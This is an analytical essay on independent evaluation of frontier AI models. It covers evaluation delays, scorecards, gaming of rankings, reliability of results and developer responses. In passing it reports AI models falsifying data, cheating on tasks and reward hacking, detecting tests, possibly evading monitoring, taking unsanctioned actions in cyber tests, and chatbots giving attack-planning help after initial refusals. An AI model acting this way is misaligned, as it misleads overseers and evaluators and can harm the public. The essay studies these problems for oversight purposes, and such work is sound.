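AISI's report on Zero Energy covers GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but not GPT-6.2 Sol, which is cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra at the same level for cyberattacks (Critical) and for biological and chemical risks (High). An attacker who wants to run many attempts would have good reason to choose GPT-6.2 Sol because it costs less.

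Businesses are moving towards frontier models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to its frontier models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between 20 April and 22 November, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. The frontier models' share of requests therefore grew about two and a half times. That share may still be small, and the figures cover only businesses. OpenAI also earns more per request from its expensive models, but there's no obvious reason to doubt the direction of the change.

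### Where to spend scarce effort

Outsiders have good reason to concentrate on the most capable models. If the strongest model can't carry out a certain attack, weaker ones almost certainly can't either, so one negative result covers many models. New dangers also tend to appear first in the most capable models, so testing these gives people the most time to prepare. For example, after AISI published its results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

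The argument is weaker once the strongest model passes the test, because GPT-6.2 Astra's success doesn't show which cheaper models could also break into the network. Evaluators have to test those separately. AISI did some of this by including GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on every attempt. This suggests that the ability to break in was new in the GPT-6 generation.

The argument also doesn't apply to safeguards or behaviour, because a weaker model can easily have worse safeguards or behave worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, falsified data far more often in Apollo's test than the more capable GPT-6 Astra did, so an outsider who tested only Astra would have missed most of the problem.

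For social harms, the number of users matters more than the model's capability. A model that performs badly in a widely spoken language can harm many people even if it is two years behind the frontier. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly focus on popular models, which partly matches this priority, but pay very little attention to models from countries with fewer resources. Some developers get little outside attention and also report little themselves. For example, the study found nothing on any of the seven areas in the launch reports for xAI's three models in the sample.

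I would therefore concentrate long capability evaluations on the few strongest models and run shorter tests of safeguards and behaviour on many more. Evaluators with time for one more model could learn more from testing GPT-6.2 Sol, or a model whose developer has published nothing, than from running another benchmark on GPT-6.2 Astra.

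## Can developers be compared fairly on how quickly outsiders test their models?

Developers can be compared fairly only to a limited extent. When a result appears on release day, the developer almost always gave someone early access and deserves credit for it. A result several weeks later is much weaker evidence about the developer, because the delay also depends on the evaluator's workload, the model's fame and whether anyone needed permission to test it. Comparing similar models tested by the same evaluator removes some of these differences, but the public record is still too small for a reliable ranking.

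### METR's reports and their dates

The table compares models' release dates with the dates of 14 of the evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR's list shows whether the developer took part in each.

| Model | Release | METR report | Company involved? | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude | 14 March 2023 | 17 March 2023 | yes | 3 |
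| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7 August 2024 | yes | 86 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | yes | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 20 June 2024 | 30 October 2024 | yes | 132 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 31 January 2025 | yes | 101 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | yes | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 12 February 2025 | no | 48 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | yes | 0 |
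| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 5 March 2025 | no | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | yes | 39 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | yes | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | yes | 0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | yes | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | yes | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | yes | 0 |

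One report covers both o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table leaves out a fifteenth report, from 27 June 2025, because it covers several DeepSeek and Qwen models with different release dates. METR produced that report without the companies' involvement.

All seven release-day reports came from partnerships, but a partnership doesn't guarantee a quick report. For five of the models that METR tested in partnership, the reports came 39 to 132 days after release, and four of those reports took longer than the report on either DeepSeek model.

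Testing time probably doesn't explain most of these waits. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, but its report came out after 39 days. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, the day after METR's report, so METR and OpenAI may have been waiting for each other.

The last slow partnership report appeared in April 2025, and all five partnership reports since then came out on release day. Between January and April 2025, when METR published reports both with and without company involvement, the partnership delays were 0, 39, 57 and 101 days, and DeepSeek's delays of 44 and 48 days fell in the middle. It would therefore be misleading to credit company involvement with the whole difference between the DeepSeek reports and the five later partnership reports. The list has no 2026 report without company involvement, so it can't show whether the gap between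 the two kinds has since widened.

Fifteen reports is a small sample. Even if company involvement made no difference, three reports picked at random would all miss release day about 12% of the time. Early access clearly makes release-day results possible, but we can't tell from this list how many days it saves on average.

The measured delay also depends on the choice of record. METR's log of time horizons first mentions DeepSeek-V3 on 27 June 2025, possibly because that entry refers to a later version of the model. Counting from the original release to that date gives a delay of 183 days instead of 48.

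### How the list misrepresents developers

The median delay in the table is 0 days for OpenAI's nine entries, 39 for Anthropic's five and 46 for DeepSeek's two. Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic did only a week better than DeepSeek, although Anthropic worked with METR and DeepSeek only published its weights.

This list makes Anthropic look worse than it should. The list includes no report on an Anthropic model between April 2025 and September 2026, but METR ran capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and put the results on its dashboard instead of writing separate reports. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate research, and published the review on 8 May, 92 days after Opus 4.6 came out. The review was different from a quick capability test, and arguably more useful.

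A ranking based on METR's reports would put Google and Meta even lower, below DeepSeek, because the list has no report on either company's models. But both companies took part in the pilot assessment of early 2026, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, and DeepSeek did not. METR says the assessment gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations.

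### Choices and circumstances

Some causes of delay are a developer's own choices and others are largely outside its control.

Giving evaluators early access is the clearest way a developer can speed up outside testing. Publishing the weights can also help, but it doesn't guarantee a quick result. CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro after 7 days, while METR had no report on it after 210 days. Both had access to the same weights, so the difference must come mainly from the evaluators.

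Developers also choose their prices, but these affect some evaluators more than others. METR gets free tokens from several developers, so those developers' list prices probably matter little to it. An academic group without free credits may have to wait for a grant or test a cheaper model.

A developer's popularity is mostly independent of how much it helps evaluators. METR tries to evaluate notable releases, and a well-known company's next model will be notable even if the company does nothing for evaluators.

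A developer that releases models often can look worse than an equally open one that releases fewer. Suppose an evaluator has time to test four models a year from each developer. It can test every model from a developer that releases one a quarter, but only a third of the models from a developer that releases one a month.

When a developer gives access to a model in stages, the measured delay before outside testing depends on which stage it is counted from. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the announcement. METR added the model's time horizon 31 days after the announcement, which was at least 73 days after Anthropic's staff could first use the model. A company that released its models publicly as soon as its staff began using them would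 have no period of internal use to count, but releasing them that early would do little to make the company safer.

### The same evaluator in the same month

The simplest way to reduce these problems is to compare models that came out around the same time and went through the same evaluator. METR's log includes four major models from November 2025, each from a different developer, though not xAI's Grok 4.1 from the same month:

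| Model | Developer | Release | Time horizon logged | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November | 19 November | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November | 3 February | 77 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 19 November | 19 November | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November | 19 December | 25 |

METR had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release, which explains its wait of zero. But Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from a smaller Chinese company, got its result sooner than models from Google and Anthropic. Open weights may have helped, or METR may have happened to have time. Gemini 3 Pro's long wait included the Christmas holidays and METR's change of method in January, neither of which Google controlled.

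OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026, and METR logged both 15 days later. The companies' medians on the list of reports, however, are 39 days apart. One pair of models can't establish that the companies are equally open, but it is a fairer comparison than the medians.

### A model for larger datasets

With enough data, a survival model could separate the causes statistically. Its main quantity is the hazard, which is the rate at which models that are still waiting get their first result. For model $i$ and evaluator $j$, a simple version is

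$h_{ij}(t) = h_{0j}(t)\,\exp\left(\beta_1 A_{ij} + \beta_2 W_i + \beta_3 \log U_i + \beta_4 \log P_i + \beta_5 R_i + \beta_6 S_i + \gamma_{d(i)}\right)$

- $h_{ij}(t)$ is the hazard on day $t$ after release.
- $h_{0j}(t)$ is evaluator $j$'s usual hazard on that day. Giving each evaluator its own baseline stops a slow evaluator from making the developers it tests look slow.
- $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the developer gave this evaluator early access, and 0 otherwise.
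- $W_i$ is 1 if the developer published the weights.
- $U_i$ is the number of people who used the developer's previous model, a measure of popularity that the new test results can't influence.
- $P_i$ is the price of a million tokens.
- $R_i$ is the number of models the developer released in the previous 90 days.
- $S_i$ is 1 if only selected customers could use the model at first.
- $\gamma_{d(i)}$ is the remaining difference between the model's developer and a reference developer.

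Each $\beta$ measures how strongly one factor raises or lowers the hazard. If $\beta_1$ is 0.69, early access doubles the hazard, because $\exp(0.69)$ is about 2. Suppose an evaluator has a constant 2% chance each day of publishing on a model it hasn't yet covered. It would have covered 45% of models by day 30. Doubling the daily chance to 4% would raise that to 71%. Models with no result yet stay in the calculation as censored observations.

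The hardest decision is which factors to include. If two developers differ only because one gives early access, a statistical model that includes $A_{ij}$ will attribute the difference to $\beta_1$ and give both the same $\gamma$, so the cooperative developer gets no credit for cooperating. To judge a developer's overall conduct, an analyst should leave out the developer's own choices, such as access and staging, and adjust only for popularity and other circumstances. Including those choices tests only whether the developers still differ when they offer the same conditions.

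It is also better to report the share of release-day results separately and use the hazard model only for later results. In METR's list, every release-day result involved a partnership, so the list can't be used to estimate how likely such a result is without one. Fitting a model to the chance of a release-day result would make the estimated effect of partnership grow without limit.

Above all, the statistical model needs far more data. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten observed events per coefficient. The analysis has ten coefficients, six for the factors and four for comparing the five developers, so it would need about 100 first results. The four big American developers released 44 major models in 2026 up to mid-November. At that rate, collecting enough results would take about two years even if outsiders tested every release.

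### What the existing indices record

Two well-known indices grade AI developers on how they handle outside testing, among other things. Neither records how many days passed before an outsider published a result.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Two directly concern outside testing: whether the company names the outsiders who evaluated its model before deployment, and whether it names the parties it contracted to evaluate risks. Others cover conditions that help evaluators, such as free credits for researchers and a policy on legal action against good-faith research. The index also gives a company credit for publishing its own risk evaluation at the same time as the model, but it has no matching indicator for the timing of outsiders' results.

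The total score is a poor guide to outside testing. IBM came first with 95 points, while Anthropic and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. But METR's list has several reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models and none on an IBM model.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has much more detail on outside tests. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It looked for information on who had tested each company's flagship model before release, how long the testers had access, what financial ties they had to the company and whether they could publish. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside evaluator was more than two weeks but no more than three.

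The index also records whether outside tests finished before the company's own staff were widely using the model. OpenAI said they finished afterwards, and Meta said they finished before. The index has no answer for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The question is valuable because it concerns risks that begin before release, but the answers don't show when the public learned the results.

The index has three other limits for this purpose:

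- It grades six indicators together as "Risk Assessment", and Future of Life Institute let its seven reviewers weigh them as they liked. OpenAI leads the category, partly because of its outside testing, but has the same C+ as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Readers can't see how much the outside testing counted.
- It covers one model per company. It lists no independent review of Anthropic's safety evaluations, although METR's review had appeared on 8 May. The reason is presumably that the index looked at Claude Opus 4.7 and METR had reviewed the argument about Opus 4.6.
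- Much of the evidence comes from the companies, and five of the nine answered the survey. The index also seems to contain a copying error. Asked whether it had released the same version that it last tested, OpenAI appears to give the same answer as Google DeepMind, complete with a reference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card.

Ranking companies by days to the first outside result would place some of them very differently than the index does. The index found no public mention of outside testing before DeepSeek released V4, which counts against the company. DeepSeek would do well on speed, because CAISI published its results within a week of the release.

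### Five separate numbers

Since one number can't capture all this, a small scorecard would be more informative. For each developer, it could report these figures over the previous year:

1. The share of new models to which the developer gave at least one outsider early access, along with the median length of that access.
2. The median number of days to the first independent result, counting models that are still waiting.
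3. The median number of days to a result from a second, unconnected evaluator. "Unconnected" should mean that it takes no money from the developer and shares no staff or funding with the first.
4. The average number of risk areas with an independent result by day 30, out of biology, cyberattacks, autonomy, deception and safeguards.
5. The share of models that outsiders had still not tested 180 days after release.

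The third figure's condition on money would matter in practice. Of the six organisations that the Future of Life Institute lists in connection with OpenAI's outside testing and checks for financial ties to the company, it records only METR and the British and American government institutes as having none.

A single score that combines the five figures can depend almost entirely on the weights. Here are two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, with invented figures. Percentages convert directly into points, except that the untested share is first subtracted from 100. Each day of delay subtracts one point, and each risk area adds 20.

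| Measure | Alder | Points | Birch | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with early access | 70% | 70 | 20% | 20 |
| Days to first result | 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Days to second evaluator | 90 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Areas covered by day 30 | 2 of 5 | 40 | 3 of 5 | 60 |
| Models never tested | 30% | 70 | 5% | 95 |

With equal weights, Birch wins by 65 points to 58. If the first two measures count double, Alder wins by 66 to 61. The lead changes when those two measures make up half of the score, compared with 40% under equal weights.

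The conversion into points matters as much as the weights. If a developer loses two points for each day of delay, down to a minimum of zero, Alder wins by 56 to 55 even with equal weights. The developers' behaviour is the same in every version. Alder gives one evaluator early access to most of its models, and outsiders never test the rest, while Birch relies mainly on several outsiders who start after release. Readers can see this difference in the five figures but not in the total.

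Such choices affect real rankings too. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 among the six companies scored in every edition, and the bottom two in 2025. Both companies' scores fell, but Wan and colleagues also replaced or changed 91 of the 100 indicators for the 2025 edition, so the new rankings don't reflect only the companies' conduct.

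### How a developer could game the ranking

Companies respond to rankings. When Wan and colleagues sent 13 companies their provisional scores in a transparency index, the companies clarified or corrected an average of about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by nearly ten points. This is mostly a good result for a transparency index, because the public gets more information, but a company could raise its score in a speed ranking without giving the public anything useful.

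The easiest way for a developer to shorten the time to first result would be to give early access to an evaluator with a quick, undemanding test. A benchmark score on launch day would reduce that time to zero days, even if nobody had checked whether the model helps with cyberattacks or deceives its users. The developer could also favour evaluators who had been positive about its previous model. The second and third delays are harder for the developer to control, so the scorecard specifies an evaluator unconnected to the developer and counts risk areas separately.

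A developer could also manipulate the dates and the list of models. It could call a test version a "preview" and count the time only from general release. It could describe a major new model as a minor update so that the model didn't count as untested. Whoever compiles the ranking should therefore set the starting date and choose the models, using a rule they publish in advance.

Early access can also be nominal. A scorecard that doesn't record the length of access would count three days with a capped connection the same as three weeks. If a contract lets the developer block publication, the developer can allow a favourable result to be published on launch day and hold back an unfavourable one. Counting the blocked test as missing would penalise this, but outsiders would have to know that the test had happened.

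Some ways of improving the score would also help customers. A developer that postponed a launch until two evaluators had published their results would score very well, and its customers could read those results before deciding whether to use the model.

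## Are early results reliable, and does anyone act on them?

Early results about new models are often imprecise, but haste is usually not the main reason. The largest uncertainties of 2026 came from how the models behaved and how the tests worked, and a few more weeks of testing would have done little to reduce them. There is less evidence that developers act on what outsiders find. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined 179 findings of significant risk and found no specific public response from the company for 154 of them.

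### Does speed cost accuracy?

In at least one case, publishing sooner would have made a result much less accurate. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 would have been roughly twice as high without METR's slow review of the model's successes.

Most of the uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol came from the model's apparent cheating. METR's three estimates, about 11, 71 and over 270 hours, differ only in how METR scored the runs it judged to be cheating. Even the lowest estimate, which follows METR's standard method, had a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR's set of tasks also contributed to the uncertainty, because discarding the suspect runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

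More time would have helped a little. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so it could have reworded them and run the tasks again. But if Sol had kept cheating, METR still wouldn't have known whether the model could do those tasks honestly.

METR's correction of March 2026 was due to its method. As METR (2026) explains, the calculation assumes that a model's chance of completing a task is

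$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's program should have chosen the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the results, but it also penalised large values of $\beta$, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, and a shallower curve through those successes takes longer to fall to 50%. To take an invented example, a model that completes 90% of two-hour tasks has a time horizon of 12.5 hours if $\beta$ is 1.2, but 18 hours if $\beta$ is 1.

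Removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had also affected older models, though less, so another two weeks of testing Claude Opus 4.6 probably wouldn't have exposed it.

Other reasonable choices change the estimate more than this correction did. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, but it falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR uses only its private tasks. Most of the difference comes from a handful of public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

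The method can even give a model a shorter time horizon for better results. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would have been steeper. Most of these variations stay within METR's wide confidence interval.

Better tests narrow the interval around METR's estimates, but they have to be prepared before a model is released. In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 a week later, and the upper end of its interval was 66 hours, about 5.5 times the estimate. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the rest would take people. Timing people on the others would take months, so waiting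 a few extra weeks after each release would not be enough.

ARC Prize's two launch-day scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ only because of the software around the model. Neither is a mistake, and running the same tests a month later would have produced the same two scores.

Some critics think the time horizon is misleading no matter how carefully METR measures it. After METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the headline figure requires only 50% success and that the tasks would still be hard enough at 80%. He is right that a model that fails half the time is not reliable, but the 80% figure is even more sensitive to the method. For Opus 4.6, reasonable ways of fitting the curve give time horizons that differ by a factor of about 2 at 80% success, compared with about 1.5 at 50%.

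Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed a small, biased sample of people and that its tasks are unrealistic, partly because software must be able to score them automatically and none involve working with other agents. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. These are good reasons not to read a time horizon as the length of job a model can take over, but they apply equally to fast and slow evaluations that use the same tasks.

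### Do developers report their own scores accurately?

Developers' own scores seem to be accurate on at least one standard benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI compared their scores with the results of its own runs, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
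| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Six of seven developers reported slightly higher scores than Epoch AI measured, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. Mistral, the eighth developer, had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. None of the differences is statistically significant.

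The test could easily have missed a modest exaggeration. Epoch AI's standard errors range from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so the test would flag a developer's score only if it was about 4 to 6 points too high. Much of that error probably comes from the limited number of questions. The developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so they would share this part of the error, making the test less sensitive than it could have been. Still, an error of a point or two wouldn't change many decisions.

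If reported scores are usually accurate, an outsider who reruns the same benchmark on launch day adds little to what the public already knows. Spot checks are still worthwhile because they take little work and catch set-up mistakes, and because developers have more reason to be honest if they know that someone may check. But evaluators don't need to rerun every benchmark on every model, and can learn more from tests that the developer didn't run or didn't publish.

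A developer can report every number accurately and still choose benchmarks that suit its model, and rerunning those benchmarks won't reveal this. For example, on the benchmarks CAISI chose, DeepSeek V4 Pro was much further behind the best American models than DeepSeek's figures had implied. Reruns also can't reveal whether a model saw the questions in training, because that would raise both the developer's score and the outsider's.

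Accurate GPQA scores are even weaker evidence that safety tests are reliable. GPQA has an answer key, so two groups that ask the same questions should get nearly the same score. In a test for deception, which has no answer key, the model may behave well because it recognises the test, so two evaluators could agree exactly and both be wrong.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

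Redwood Research argues that assessments of models' alignment are less reliable than developers make them sound. Anthropic, for example, concluded from its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that the model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, but it was only "moderately confident" that the assessment was reliable enough to support this. METR, an outside evaluator, also relies on such assessments in its risk report on four companies' internal models, although it is more open about how they might mislead.

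### Do results change what developers do?

Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described evaluation to NPR as a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before they decide whether to release a model. Developers do sometimes act on the results, and have fixed problems that British and American government testers found in unreleased models.

To find out how often it happens, the Belfer Center researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings in stages:

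- The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
- Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer, and concerned hazards that developers' own safety frameworks treat as credible.
- Of the 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- Only 25 of the 179 (14%) had a specific and proportionate public response from the company.

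A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. This is a sensible standard for judging public accountability, since readers can check whether a response meets it. But it is too strict for estimating how often developers act on problems, because it excludes any fix that a company made quietly or announced without crediting the outsider.

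Companies have reasons to avoid detailed announcements, which could help attackers who still use an older version and would tell customers that the product had been unsafe. The study also can't include problems that evaluators reported privately before a release and developers fixed before anyone published. Outsiders may well have the most influence in those cases.

The true share of findings that companies ignored could therefore be far below 86%. The study doesn't show how far, because outsiders can't see private responses. Recent findings may also lower the response rate, since companies had less than four months to respond publicly to a report from August 2026 before the study came out on 18 November. These findings resemble the censored observations in data on evaluation delay, because a response may still arrive.

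The researchers found that policymakers had also taken up 40 of the 211 adverse results (19%), but only one of these cases involved binding action. After AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the British cyber agency advised discarding risk analyses from 2025 or earlier. That advice, which came too late for the study, was also non-binding.

A US investigation shows how hard it can be to tell whether a finding led to a fix. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that all four refused some requests at first but gave useful information within 12 hours of testing. The GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable", though some of the information was wrong. Anthropic questioned whether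 the chatbots had given investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search, which the GAO hadn't tested.

The GAO's report is dated 16 October but became public only on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). By then the companies had newer models, and all four described work to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI also reran on GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of the responses the GAO had reviewed. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI found that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives.

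The safeguards may have improved, but the evidence comes from the companies, and they might have made the same changes without the GAO. The investigators could find out fairly easily whether the safeguards improved by repeating their tests on the current models, but that wouldn't show whether their findings had caused the improvement.

After investigating AI research at Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz writes that the report led many people to expect faster progress. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. But because the policy is Anthropic's, neither METR nor Cotra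 can make the company act on that reading.

The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and transport. A much smaller step would be to require developers to say publicly, within a fixed time, what they had done about each serious finding or why they had done nothing. Outsiders could then tell whether a problem had been fixed privately or not at all.

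### During training, at release or afterwards?

If Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn is right that a misaligned model can do harm during training and internal tests, outside testing just before release comes too late for the most serious risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) uses the attack on Hugging Face to argue that tests through an external interface reveal too little about risks inside a company, and that evaluators need access to its systems, staff and documents.

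In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said the model's misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring caught it. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model shows less misbehaviour, it might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators can't distinguish these cases with a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

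Released models can also give a misleading picture of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the results for Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

Earlier testing has problems too. The model may change before release, and the tests themselves can be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face and the unsanctioned actions during AISI's cyber tests showed. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and better monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to contain something much smarter than the people who built the container.

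There is also a strong case for testing after release, because a product can change a great deal under the same name. Developers add tools and adjust safeguards, and users find new ways around those safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

Many more people can evaluate a model once it is public. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that policy debates focus too much on pre-release tests by developers and their contractors. Independent researchers are more numerous, have fewer conflicts of interest and can respond quickly when a new problem appears.

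Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is an example of this continuing work. The company measures 17 indicators of risk and says it pays for the public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the tracker's rates of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

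Differences this large are useful to customers choosing a model today. The low figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret, because OpenAI says the model shows more signs of detecting tests than its predecessor. Gray Swan has worked on OpenAI's system card and developed new safety tests with Nvidia, so it isn't fully independent of the companies it ranks.

Evaluators don't have the staff to test every model at every stage, so it makes sense to time each test to the risk it covers. Harm from a model's own actions can begin inside the company, so outsiders need to look for it there. METR followed its pilot assessment of early 2026 with a second one from August to October. Misuse by customers depends on the safeguards they face, so tests for it should continue for as long as the product is on sale.

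Open-weight models need more of this work before release. If evaluators find a serious problem a week after the weights come out, the finding may help defenders prepare, but it is too late to keep the model from attackers.
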